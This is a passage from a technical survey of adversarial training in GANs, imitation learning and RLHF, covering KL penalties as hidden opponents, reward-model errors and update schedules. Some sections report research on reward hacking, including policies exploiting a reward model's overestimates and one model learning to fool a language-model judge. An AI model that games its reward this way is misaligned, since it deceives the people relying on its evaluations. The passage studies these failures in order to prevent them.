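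*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) tested for this effect by training image GANs with discriminators of eight sizes and estimating the variety of each generator's images from how often duplicates appeared. For the two smallest discriminators, a batch of 400 images contained a duplicate at least half the time. If every image the generator could make were equally likely, there would be only about 115,000 of them. Variety grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator and then levelled off. The paper calls this a crude first test because it varied only the discriminator's width, but the trend matches the theory's prediction.

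Imitation learning has a similar trade-off. Matching the occupancy measure exactly would prohibit every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations, even if the expert never had the chance to visit it. Ho and Ermon give this as a reason to use a softer penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training a GAN's discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would make it overfit.

### Rewards and critics

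"Critic" has two meanings in this literature. In a Wasserstein GAN, the critic is the evaluator. In RL, the critic estimates the action value Q(s, a), which includes future rewards, whereas a reward function scores only the current step.

GAIL's discriminator scores each state-action pair, and the policy update uses Q, the total of these scores over the rest of the run. Suppose a car turns its wheel slightly too far. The discriminator may give this action an almost normal score, but if the car ends up in a ditch two seconds later, the scores that follow will be low, which lowers Q for the turn. More demonstrations could change the discriminator's score for the turn itself, while changing how the policy recovers from the turn would change Q even with the discriminator fixed.

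The distinction is harder to see in a GAN, where each image is a complete run with a single step. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) uses this single-step view to describe a GAN as a modified actor-critic method. The actor sets every pixel of an image in one action. The critic then receives either this image or a real one, chosen at random, and the reward is 1 if the image is real and 0 if not. The critic learns to predict the reward from the image, as a GAN's discriminator does.

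Some adjustments make the match exact. The actor must not see the real image, since it could copy that image. The critic uses a classifier's loss instead of the usual squared error, and the actor learns nothing from rounds in which the environment shows a real image. The gradient that the critic passes to the actor also needs rescaling.

The actor in this environment cannot affect its reward. A random choice decides whether the image is real, so every policy earns an average of 0.5 and the true policy gradient is always zero. The critic nevertheless learns patterns that predict the reward. In the three-output example, A is real 75% of the time, so the critic values it at 0.75 and the actor produces it more often. The share of real images stays the same, but A becomes less reliable evidence of a real image, so the critic lowers its estimate.

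Pfau and Vinyals argue that this is why GAN training is adversarial and ordinary actor-critic training is not. In an RL problem, an actor that follows an accurate critic earns more reward, and the two networks' objectives are compatible. In a GAN, the actor is the generator, and it follows a correlation that disappears as it does so. An RL problem with fully visible states also always has a deterministic best policy, whereas a GAN's generator has to keep producing a whole distribution.

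Pfau and Vinyals hoped that comparing GANs with RL would help techniques move between the two fields, but the results were mixed. Both fields had already found it useful to freeze one network when it gets too far ahead of the other. RL critics train on a buffer of old actions, but when they gave a GAN's discriminator a buffer of old images, the generator did not converge to the right distribution even on simple data. An RL critic can learn from old actions because the reward for an action stays the same, whereas the probability that an image is real depends on what the current generator produces.

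### Does the choice matter in practice?

As with the two KL divergences, the choice among f-divergences affects the final result only when the generator cannot match its target or the evaluator is not optimal. Nowozin and colleagues showed this by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of several. The learned mean was 1.03 with KL(p‖q), 1.56 with KL(q‖p) and 0.62 with the chi-squared divergence. Of the five models they trained, each scored best on the divergence it was trained on, and some scored poorly on others. The model trained on KL(q‖p) had a chi-squared divergence of 1.40, compared with 0.65 for the model trained on chi-squared.

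Their results on images are less clear. On handwritten digits, they scored each trained model by estimating how likely it made a set of test images, with higher scores being better. KL(p‖q) scored 416 and chi-squared 429, compared with 305 for the original GAN loss and −708 for another f-divergence, the squared Hellinger distance. But the Jensen-Shannon version scored 367, even though its objective differs from the GAN's only by a constant and so has identical gradients. The 62-point gap must come from chance or from details of the training runs. Nowozin and colleagues saw variations of up to 50 between repetitions and called the results inconclusive. On photographs of classrooms, the GAN, KL and Hellinger versions produced equally realistic images.

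In imitation learning, the set of allowed evaluators has made a clearer difference. Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with two methods whose rewards are linear in features, one with Abbeel and Ng's constraint and one with Syed and Schapire's. All three trained the same policy network with the same amount of experience. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole, the linear methods mostly nearly matched the expert. On the simulated four-legged ant, both did worse than random actions. GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on almost every harder task and dataset size, and equalled the expert on a simulated humanoid.

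How to turn the discriminator's output into a reward is a separate choice. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call this the reward-assignment function. It takes the estimated log-ratio ℓ = log(ρ_E/ρ_π) and returns the policy's reward. GAIL uses log(1 + e^ℓ), adversarial IRL uses ℓ itself, and FAIRL, a method designed for KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π), uses −ℓe^ℓ. Manu Orsini and colleagues compared such functions, all designed by hand, across many tasks in 2021.

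Chirra and colleagues searched for a better one automatically. They started with four known functions and asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to combine pairs of them into new ones, written as code. They then trained a policy with each candidate on a small version of the game Space Invaders and kept those whose behaviour was closest to the expert's in Wasserstein distance. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best function was

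r(ℓ) = ½ sigmoid(ℓ) (tanh(ℓ) + 1).

In that game, it reduced the distance to the expert by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the normalised score by 12.5%. It did better than all four known functions on two other small games, Asterix and Breakout. On five simulated robots, its mean score was significantly higher than theirs, but its median was slightly below that of adversarial IRL.

The new function stays between 0 and 1 and is almost zero when ℓ is below about −1.8, a region that Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour. Its values for A, B and C are 0.675, 0.25 and 0.006, compared with 1.39, 0.69 and 0.18 for GAIL. Chirra and colleagues suggest that GAIL's rewards for poor actions add noise to training. As evidence, policies trained with the new function settled on more definite actions, and a plain sigmoid, which falls to zero more slowly, did worse. But the new function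 does not correspond to any f-divergence, so no theorem guarantees that the policy will end up matching the expert.

FAIRL did badly on both sets of tasks. Chirra and colleagues attribute this to its rewards, which fall without limit as ℓ rises. The three-output example suggests another problem. FAIRL's function gives A a reward of −3.30 and C a reward of 0.32, so the policy would next produce C even more often. The derivative of KL(p‖q) gives them scores of 3 and 0.2, which favour A instead. FAIRL uses the formula inside the divergence as its reward and treats the density ratio as fixed, although the ratio changes with the policy.

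Even adding a constant to the reward can change the policy if runs differ in length. The simulated robots' runs were all the same length, so a constant had no effect. In the games, a run could end early, so a policy with mostly negative rewards could improve its total by losing quickly. Chirra and colleagues think this is why adversarial IRL did poorly in the games, although it did slightly better than GAIL on the robots.

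They also compared GAIL with the new function under several limits on the discriminator. The table shows the average score over the three games, scaled so that random play is 0 and the expert is 1.

| Limit on the discriminator | GAIL | New function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

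The new function did better in three of the five cases. GAIL's score varied from 0.32 to 0.85 with its reward function unchanged. That range is wider than the difference between the two functions in any row. The theory of f-divergences does not predict this variation, because it assumes a discriminator that has reached its unrestricted optimum.

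## The generator's regulariser and its reading as a hidden opponent

In RLHF, the generator regulariser λΩ(π) is the KL penalty β KL(π‖π₀). With a fixed reward, the best policy under this penalty has an exact formula. The penalty also equals the most that an imaginary opponent could reduce the policy's expected reward by altering the reward function within a budget. Regularised RL is therefore a two-player game even though the actual reward never changes.

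### The best policy for a fixed reward

Let Z = E_π₀[exp(r/β)], and define the distribution

π⋆(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z.

Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π⋆/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π⋆).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π⋆. To get the best policy, we therefore multiply each output's anchor probability by exp(r/β) and rescale, which statisticians call exponential tilting. An output that the anchor never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Dai and Du describe such a policy as a residual energy-based model, in which the energy corrects a base distribution that is already good. Solving the formula for r gives the implicit reward used in DPO.

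Entropy regularisation is the case of a uniform anchor, with an objective that is larger by the constant β log n.

Suppose the anchor is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the rewards of A, B and C are (2, 1, 0), and β = 1. The tilted weights are 0.2e² = 1.478, 0.3e = 0.815 and 0.5, so Z = 2.793 and the policy is (0.529, 0.292, 0.179). Other values of β give the following policies.

| β | Policy (A, B, C) | Average reward | KL(π‖π₀) | β log Z |
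|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.256, 0.315, 0.429) | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 1 | (0.529, 0.292, 0.179) | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | (0.801, 0.163, 0.037) | 1.76 | 0.92 | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | (0.990, 0.010, 0.0001) | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.68 |

As β shrinks towards zero, the probability that the policy produces A approaches 1, and the divergence rises towards log 5, or 1.61. If A and B had tied for the highest reward, the policy would have divided its probability between them in the anchor's ratio of 2 to 3.

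Some training runs periodically reset the anchor to the current policy. If each round reaches its optimum, two rounds at β = 1 multiply the original anchor by exp(r) twice, which gives the policy in the row for β = 0.5. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that i rounds are equivalent in this sense to a single round with β/i. In their experiments, however, a one-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts beat reference summaries 62% of the time with a fixed anchor and 78% with resets, and lowering β with a fixed anchor did not close the gap. The formula gives the policy at the optimum, which a real run may not reach.

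RL algorithms often add another KL penalty that compares the new policy with the policy just before the update. This limits the size of each step but doesn't pull the policy back to where training began. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) distinguishes this penalty from the one for leaving the anchor.

### The penalty as a second player

The formula for π⋆ also shows where the opponent comes from. Put any function Δ in place of r. The objective can't exceed its maximum, so

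E_π[Δ] − β KL(π‖π₀) ≤ β log E_π₀[exp(Δ/β)].

Rearranging gives a lower bound on the KL penalty for every Δ. The bound is exact when Δ = β log(π/π₀), and hence

β KL(π‖π₀) = max over Δ of E_π[Δ] − β log E_π₀[exp(Δ/β)].

Adding a constant to Δ changes neither side, so we can choose the constant that makes the last term zero. Regularised RL then becomes

max_π min_Δ E_π[r − Δ], subject to E_π₀[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

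The opponent subtracts Δ from the reward, and the constraint limits which Δ it can choose. In the common objective, r − Δ becomes the evaluator, the constraint moves into ψ, and no generator regulariser remains. If we leave the penalty in Ω, the maximisation in RL with a frozen reward is trivial because the evaluator is fixed. Writing the penalty as an opponent makes the maximisation a real one, over Δ.

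For the three outputs at β = 1, the opponent's best choice is Δ = (0.973, −0.027, −1.027). This takes reward from A, leaves B almost unchanged and adds reward to C. All three perturbed rewards then equal log Z = 1.027, so changing the policy would gain nothing. The terms in the budget are 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179, which are the policy's probabilities and so sum to one.

Other policies have lower worst-case rewards. The opponent can lower the reward of a policy that always produces A by log 5, to 0.39. It can't lower the anchor policy's average reward at all, but that average is only 0.7. The equilibrium resembles that of a GAN, where the final discriminator is also flat.

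### Which changes to the reward the guarantee covers

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the opponent's options for problems with many states. With a KL penalty, the permitted perturbations satisfy

Σₐ π₀(a | s) exp(Δ(s, a)/β) ≤ 1

in every state s. For any reward r − Δ in this set, the policy earns at least the value of its regularised objective. A larger β allows larger perturbations, so stronger regularisation protects against more. The budget also forces trade-offs. The opponent can lower the reward of one action by at most β log(1/π₀(a | s)), and only by raising the rewards of the others. In the example the limits are 1.61 for A, 1.20 for B and 0.69 for C.

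Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a more general duality, for any objective that is concave in the occupancy measure. Their opponent may choose any reward r′ but pays a price for it. With an entropy regulariser, the price is

β maxₛ (E_u[exp((r(s, a) − r′(s, a))/β)] − 1),

where E_u averages over actions chosen uniformly, so only the state with the largest perturbation counts. They also proved that the regularised policy is an optimal policy for the worst-case reward, with no regulariser. That sounds stronger than it is. For an entropy regulariser they show that the worst-case reward can take the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state. This is pure reward shaping, the kind of term that adversarial IRL cannot detect from demonstrations, and every policy earns the same total from it. The regularised policy is optimal for this reward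 because all policies are.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied entropy regularisation with a weight of one. Their set contains the rewards r − Δ for which

E_π[Σₜ log Σₐ exp(Δ(sₜ, a))] ≤ ε,

with a sum over actions where the KL version has an average over the anchor. Brekelmans and colleagues point out an odd consequence. If the constraint is Σₐ exp(Δ(s, a)) ≤ 1 in each state, the original reward is not in the set, since Δ = 0 makes the sum equal to the number of actions. For rewards of (2, 1, 0), the entropy objective has a maximum of 2.41, which is more than any policy could earn from the original reward. The worst-case perturbation only ever raises rewards. Using the KL divergence from a uniform anchor instead lowers the value by log 3, to 1.31, and brings the original reward back into the set. The best policy is the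 same in both cases, but the guarantee is not.

Eysenbach and Levine also proved a lower bound on the reward when the environment's transition probabilities change from p to p̃. The objective of maximum-entropy RL gives this bound when the reward is replaced with a more pessimistic one, (1/T) log r plus the entropy of the next state, where r must be positive and T is the number of steps. The bound covers those p̃ for which the expected sum over time steps of log ∬ p/p̃, integrated over actions and next states, stays within a limit that grows with the policy's entropy.

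In their experiments, a simulated robot learned to insert a peg in a hole and was then tested with the hole shifted in the worst way a search could find. Standard RL and maximum-entropy RL both coped with small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and beyond that neither did. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard RL policy always used the same one. Their test of reward robustness is less informative because it scored policies on the worst-case reward r − log π, whose average is the expected reward plus the entropy. Maximum-entropy RL trains on this quantity, so it was bound to have an advantage.

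Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in the opposite direction, starting with a set of possible reward errors and deriving the regulariser as the largest average loss that any error in the set could cause the policy. Suppose each reward could be too high by up to c, independently of the others. The worst case then lowers every policy's average reward by exactly c, so the regulariser is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. If the error vector (Δ_A, Δ_B, Δ_C) instead has a Euclidean length of at most c, the regulariser is c times the length of the vector of action probabilities, which is smallest for a uniform policy. Spreading out the policy makes it more robust only when the opponent has to divide a limited total error among the actions. Derman and colleagues also show that a policy regulariser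 covers errors in the reward alone, and that uncertain transitions require a further term that depends on the value function.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that maximum-entropy RL can solve the robust problem for any set of rewards, given a suitable training reward. The proof sets this training reward to log π, where π is the robust policy itself, so one has to solve the robust problem before using the result.

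### Errors in a learned reward model

The opponent's budget is a mathematical consequence of the penalty. Nobody derived it from the mistakes that reward models make, so those mistakes may lie outside it. Let r⋆ be the true reward and Δ = r − r⋆ the reward model's error. The inequality that introduced the opponent gives, for every policy,

E_π[r⋆] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) − β log E_π₀[exp(Δ/β)].

The last term measures how much the error weakens the guarantee. It depends on an exponential average, which a few large overestimates can dominate even if the anchor policy hardly ever produces the overestimated answers.

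Suppose the anchor gives one useless answer with a probability of one in a million. The true reward is 0 for every answer, but the reward model scores this one 20 and the rest 0. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures a reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error on answers from the anchor policy, which here is only 0.0004. But exp(20) is about 485 million, so at β = 1 the best policy gives the useless answer 99.8% of the time. The regularised objective and the error term are both 6.19, so the guarantee is that the true reward is at least zero. Raising β to 2 reduces the useless answer's share to about 2%.

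Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the extreme version of this problem, in which the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. The exponential average is then infinite for every β, so the inequality gives no finite bound. They proved that some policies can have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the anchor, while their true quality is no better than the anchor's. For example, suppose the anchor makes an error of size t with probability 1/t³. A policy that makes it with probability 10/t gains about 10 in proxy reward. Its divergence from the anchor is about 0.15 nats if t is a thousand and 0.0003 nats if t is a million.

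Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β shrinks. To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, including Starling 7B. Rewards for ordinary text from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, hence light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have increased divergence by 13 nats and reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those models, but they concern the distribution of rewards, not of errors. Kwa and colleagues also think real errors probably depend on quality, whereas their positive theorem assumes independence.

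Even when the error is within the opponent's budget, the guarantee may be of little use, because it sets a minimum for the policy's reward but not for its improvement over the anchor. In the three-output example, the perturbed rewards (1.03, 1.03, 5) are within the budget. If they were the true rewards, the trained policy would earn 1.74, above its guaranteed 1.03, but the untrained anchor would earn 3.01.

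*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related criticism that the penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy close to the anchor but leaves the faulty reward unchanged. Pessimistic RLHF addresses this by deriving the set of plausible rewards from the preference data.

How much the penalty helps should therefore depend on the reward, and experiments by Ackermann and colleagues fit this. They trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. When a rule checked the final answer, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52% accuracy without a KL penalty and 44% with one. When a language model judged the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%. Several recent large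 training runs with rule-based rewards have dropped the penalty.

### Other divergences from the anchor

Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence changes how strongly the policy reacts to a high reward. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the best policy as

π(x) = π₀(x) (f′)⁻¹((r(x) − c)/β),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the derivative of f and the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The table applies this to the three outputs and to the useless answer with a score of 20 (at β = 1). The same β does not mean the same strength for different divergences, so the shape of the response matters more than the exact numbers.

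| Penalty | π/π₀ as the reward rises | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.2 | Useless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π₀) | Grows exponentially | (0.529, 0.292, 0.179) | (0.990, 0.010, 0.0001) | 99.8% |
| KL(π₀‖π) | β/(c − r) | (0.566, 0.222, 0.212) | (0.894, 0.057, 0.049) | 95% |
| Chi-squared | Grows linearly, from zero | (0.330, 0.345, 0.325) | (0.700, 0.300, 0) | 0.001% |
| KL(π‖π₀) + chi-squared | Almost linear when large | (0.290, 0.327, 0.383) | (0.626, 0.341, 0.033) | 0.001% |

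(Wu and colleagues call KL(π‖π₀) the reverse KL, while Brekelmans and colleagues call it the forward KL.)

The penalty KL(π₀‖π) mainly punishes a policy for abandoning answers that the anchor gives. It does little to stop the policy from adopting a strange new one. The chi-squared penalty does stop it, and its opponent shows why. In the inequality for the true reward, the exponential error term becomes

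E_π₀[Δ] + E_π₀[Δ²]/(4β).

This contains the mean squared error on the anchor's answers, which developers can estimate. For the useless answer it is about 0.0001, so the guarantee is almost intact. But the penalty treats a rare answer that really deserves a score of 20 in the same way, so the policy would hardly ever learn to give it.

A pure chi-squared penalty can also reduce an answer's probability to zero, as it does with C at β = 0.2. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the general condition: an answer can drop out if f′ stays finite as the probability ratio approaches zero. The opponent then equalises the perturbed rewards of only the remaining answers. In the example, the perturbed rewards of A and B are both 1.35 and that of C is 0.75, so moving probability back to C would lower the policy's expected perturbed reward. Adding the KL term prevents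 answers from dropping out, because its derivative contains log(π/π₀), which goes to minus infinity as π approaches zero. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) combines the chi-squared and KL terms in a version of DPO that learns from ratings as well as preferences.

Wu and colleagues report that Audrey Huang and colleagues, who proposed the mixed penalty for RLHF in 2025, found that it reduced overoptimisation. The theorems in Wu and colleagues' paper don't explain that advantage. They show that the total shortfall from the best policy grows only as log T over T rounds with either the KL or the mixed penalty, though the constants differ. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that people keep comparing new answers, so the reward model's errors shrink during training.

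Mohri (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, had a different reason to replace the KL divergence. His game sets a goal for the distribution of final answers, such as making answers to paraphrased questions agree. The opponent chooses a target distribution q over answers, and the policy's reward is β log q. Training estimates q from a small group of samples. An answer with a probability of 5% is missing from about two thirds of groups of eight. Its estimated probability is then zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this reward discourages rare answers too strongly. Some other divergences turn the reward into a polynomial in q, which a group of samples can estimate without bias.

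### Why a gradient penalty is a different device

The KL penalty is equivalent to a limit on a hidden opponent, so it and a GAN's gradient penalty both limit an evaluator. But strengthening the KL penalty by raising β gives the hidden opponent more functions to choose from, whereas a stronger gradient penalty leaves the discriminator with fewer.

The limits also constrain different things. A gradient penalty limits how much scores can differ between similar outputs, and it needs no starting reward. In regularised RL, the limit is on how far the opponent can change a given reward, regardless of how similar the outputs are. If A and C were nearly identical images, a slope limit would force their scores to be close, but the opponent could still subtract 0.97 from A's reward and add 1.03 to C's.

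In a Wasserstein GAN, a generator that matches the data remains the best one under any slope limit above zero, because no evaluator can tell two identical distributions apart. But the KL penalty changes the solution at every positive β, as the first table shows.

One objective can regularise both the evaluator and the generator. Husain and colleagues consider imitation learning in which the evaluator's slope may not exceed L and the policy receives an entropy bonus. The slope limit restricts the rewards that the opponent can use against the policy, while the bonus lets the opponent perturb those rewards subject to a penalty. Dai and Du describe a similar division in a generalised maximum-entropy problem, where a model q should stay close to a base distribution and approximately match the average features of the data. The choice of divergence determines the form of q, as in the table above.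 The tolerance for mismatched features becomes a penalty on the evaluator's weights, so penalising the evaluator corresponds to accepting a less exact match with the target rather than to staying near the base distribution.

Ackermann and colleagues use a third device, gradient regularisation, which penalises the squared gradient of the policy's expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters. This favours flat maxima, where small changes to the policy make little difference to its reward. The idea is that an exploitable mistake in a reward model often looks like a narrow peak. The term depends on both the reward and the policy, so it fits neither ψ(r) nor Ω(π). Their proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas text is discrete, and the method offers no protection against a mistake that is broad and flat.

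Gradient regularisation worked better than the KL penalty in the experiments. A three-billion-parameter model trained on preference data beat reference answers 59% of the time with gradient regularisation, 53% with a KL penalty and 44% with neither. On the mathematics problems with a language model as judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 68% with gradient regularisation and 55.5% with the KL penalty.

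## Who moves when: frozen, alternating and simultaneous evaluators

The common objective L(π, r) does not specify when each player updates. Schedules range from GANs, which alternate small steps between the players, to RLHF, which finishes training the reward model before it starts training the policy. In some min-max problems all these schedules lead to the same answer, but with neural networks they often lead to different ones.

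### When the order makes no difference

The minimax theorem gives conditions under which min_π max_r L equals max_r min_π L. The permitted generators and the permitted evaluators must each form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two members is also in the set. One of the two sets must be compact, which in finite dimensions means closed and bounded. L must be convex in π and concave in r, and it must meet some technical continuity conditions. The common objective meets these conditions if there are finitely many outputs, π can be any distribution over them, and Ω and ψ are convex. The term E_π[r] is linear in r, and it is also linear in π because mixing two generators averages their expected scores.

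The order of moves can change the value of the game if the generator cannot mix outputs. Suppose there are three outputs, A, B and C, with target probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), scores are limited to between −½ and ½, and Ω is left out. If the generator can be any distribution, both orders give a value of 0. If it must always produce the same output and moves first, its best choice is A, and the evaluator can then achieve a gap of 0.4. If the evaluator moves first, the generator will pick the highest-scoring output, so the evaluator does best to score all three equally, which gives a gap of 0.

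Network weights cause a similar problem. If a generator has a single weight θ and always outputs the number θ, its average score is r(θ), which can have any number of peaks, so L need not be convex in θ. Averaging the weights −1 and 1 gives a generator that outputs 0, whereas an equal mixture of the two generators outputs −1 half the time and 1 half the time. The theorem therefore covers distributions and score functions, but not the weights that training changes. Convergence proofs exist for special cases. *Provably Global Convergence of Actor-Critic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves that an actor-critic method reaches the global optimum of the linear quadratic regulator, a classical control problem.

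### The smallest unstable game

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the two orders have equal value. Gradient steps may still fail to find the equilibrium. The smallest example has one number per player: x minimises xy and y maximises it. The objective is linear in each number, and the equilibrium is (0, 0). If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

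x ← x − 0.1y, y ← y + 0.1x,

and the new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²).

Every step increases the distance from the equilibrium by about half a per cent, so 100 steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. Starting from (1, 0), the players circle the equilibrium just over one and a half times and arrive near (−1.41, −0.85). Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it, and 1,000 steps of size 0.01 still multiply the distance by 1.05. If the players alternate, so that y responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant and the distance stays between 0.97 and 1.03.

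A GAN can circle in much the same way, as the generator moves towards high scores and the discriminator then lowers them.

Averaging the positions over time is one remedy. Over the first 100 simultaneous steps, the average position is only 0.26 from the equilibrium, although the last position is 1.64 away. With a fixed step size, the growing spiral eventually moves the average away from the equilibrium as well, but with alternating steps the average keeps improving and is within 0.03 after 1,000 steps. Some guarantees for self-play likewise bound the duality gap of an average policy. In a game over distributions, averaging means sampling from a mixture of past generators. GAN developers have used a version that needs fewer resources, called historical averaging, which penalises the distance between a network's parameters and their past average. Pfau and Vinyals remark that an average of parameters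 has no intuitive meaning but that the method effectively prevents oscillations.

A second remedy is to have the players learn on different time scales, usually with the evaluator faster. This alone does not stop them from spiralling outward in the game xy. If x takes steps of size a and y takes steps of size b, a suitably weighted distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + ab) per step. Different time scales fail here because y has no finite best response unless x is exactly zero. A penalty on the evaluator gives y one. In the game xy − y²/2, the best response is y = x, and 100 simultaneous steps of size 0.1 from (1, 0) bring the players to within 0.01 of the equilibrium.

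The third remedy is to solve one player's problem fully before each step of the other. In the penalised game, setting y = x each time turns the update for x into x ← 0.9x, which leaves a distance of about 0.00003 after 100 steps. A Wasserstein GAN approximates this by taking five critic steps per generator step.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) compared such schedules on a one-step decision problem in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*. Simultaneous actor-critic training cycled, even with two time scales, while a leader-follower version converged to the equilibrium. The paper also describes theorems by others under which actor-critic training with a faster critic converges to a local Nash equilibrium, but those theorems require a stability condition that the plain game xy does not meet.

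### Is RLHF a leader-follower game?

Standard RLHF runs two optimisations in sequence. It first fits a reward model, only to minimise prediction error on a fixed set of comparisons, and then trains the policy as a best response to that reward model. People often describe this as a Stackelberg game in which the reward model leads and the policy follows. The order of training matches, but a Stackelberg leader anticipates the follower's response, and fitting the reward model doesn't take the policy's response into account. A developer who plans to train the policy ten times longer would fit exactly the same reward model.

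A true leader-follower problem is a bilevel optimisation, which has the form

minimise f(x, y⋆(x)) over x, where y⋆(x) minimises g(x, y) over y.

The leader's gradient, or hypergradient, has two parts. The first is the direct effect of x on f. The second is the effect of x on the follower's response, multiplied by the effect of that response on f. In a zero-sum game f = −g, so f is flat in y at the follower's optimum and the second part vanishes. A GAN's generator can therefore treat a perfectly trained discriminator as fixed. RLHF is not zero-sum, because the reward model minimises prediction error while the policy maximises reward, so the second part generally remains. Yang and colleagues note that min-max problems are a special case of bilevel problems, which are NP-hard in general even when both objectives are linear.

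Some researchers have made the reward model a real leader. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) computes the preference loss on samples from the policy that the reward produces. The loss is therefore higher when the reward leads the policy to answers that the reward ranks wrongly, an error that a fixed dataset might not reveal. *PARL* (2023) uses the same order of play and estimates the hypergradient directly. This requires solving a linear system with the matrix of second derivatives of the follower's loss, and for a neural network that matrix is far too large to invert. Prakash and colleagues criticise PARL's iterative solver because its errors can become arbitrarily large when the matrix is close to singular. With their own low-rank approximation, bilevel training matched or outperformed PPO, a standard RL algorithm, on a range of control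 tasks. The follower in those tests was an ordinary RL critic, so the results do not show how the method would work with human preferences.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, make the policy the leader instead. In iterative RLHF, developers repeatedly collect preferences on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them, so today's answers affect tomorrow's rewards. A policy that took this into account would maximise

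r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩,

where I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when answer y gets slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction of change that most raises the average reward of the policy's answers. Gauthier and colleagues call the second term parameter steering. Standard iterative RLHF leaves it out.

A simplified version of the term counts only the effect of an answer on its own score r. If the reward model learns by squared error and the true value of the answer is u, one training step changes the score in proportion to −(r − u)‖∇r‖². The simplified term therefore lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones. The exact term is less benign because it also rewards answers that push the reward model into overrating the policy's output. Both versions vanish if the reward model can represent the true values and has learned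 them. This fits an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, who varied the size of the reward model and found that standard training failed most often when the model was too small to represent the true values.

They also tested the simplified correction on language models. A one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, while a frozen model of the same size supplied the preferences. On 817 test questions, the corrected model won 440 comparisons with standard iterative RLHF and lost 256. This version used the true preferences to choose among answers, which standard training did not. A more practical version, which estimates the correction from changes between successive reward models, won 242, lost 201 and tied 374. The theory also assumes that the reward model has a single best setting of its parameters, which large networks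 don't have.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) removes the reward model. Its leader and follower are both policies, and the follower's response depends on what the leader has committed to. Because the method learns directly from pairwise preferences, it can handle cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single reward can represent.

### Optimising against a frozen evaluator

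In the game xy, suppose we freeze the evaluator y at 0.1 and train only the generator x, which minimizes the payoff. The payoff becomes 0.1x, so x decreases without bound, moving ever further from the equilibrium at 0, even though the frozen evaluator is only slightly wrong.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example closer to RLHF. A prompt has a good answer, a mediocre one and a bad one, with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The anchor policy produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The reward is a weighted average of acceptability (60%) and a spurious score (40%). If we set the spurious score to 1 for the bad answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. This reward looks reliable on the anchor's answers, where its correlation with acceptability is 0.82 because the bad answer is so rare. The table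 shows the best policy as the weight β of the KL penalty falls.

| β | KL from anchor | Average reward | True acceptability | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
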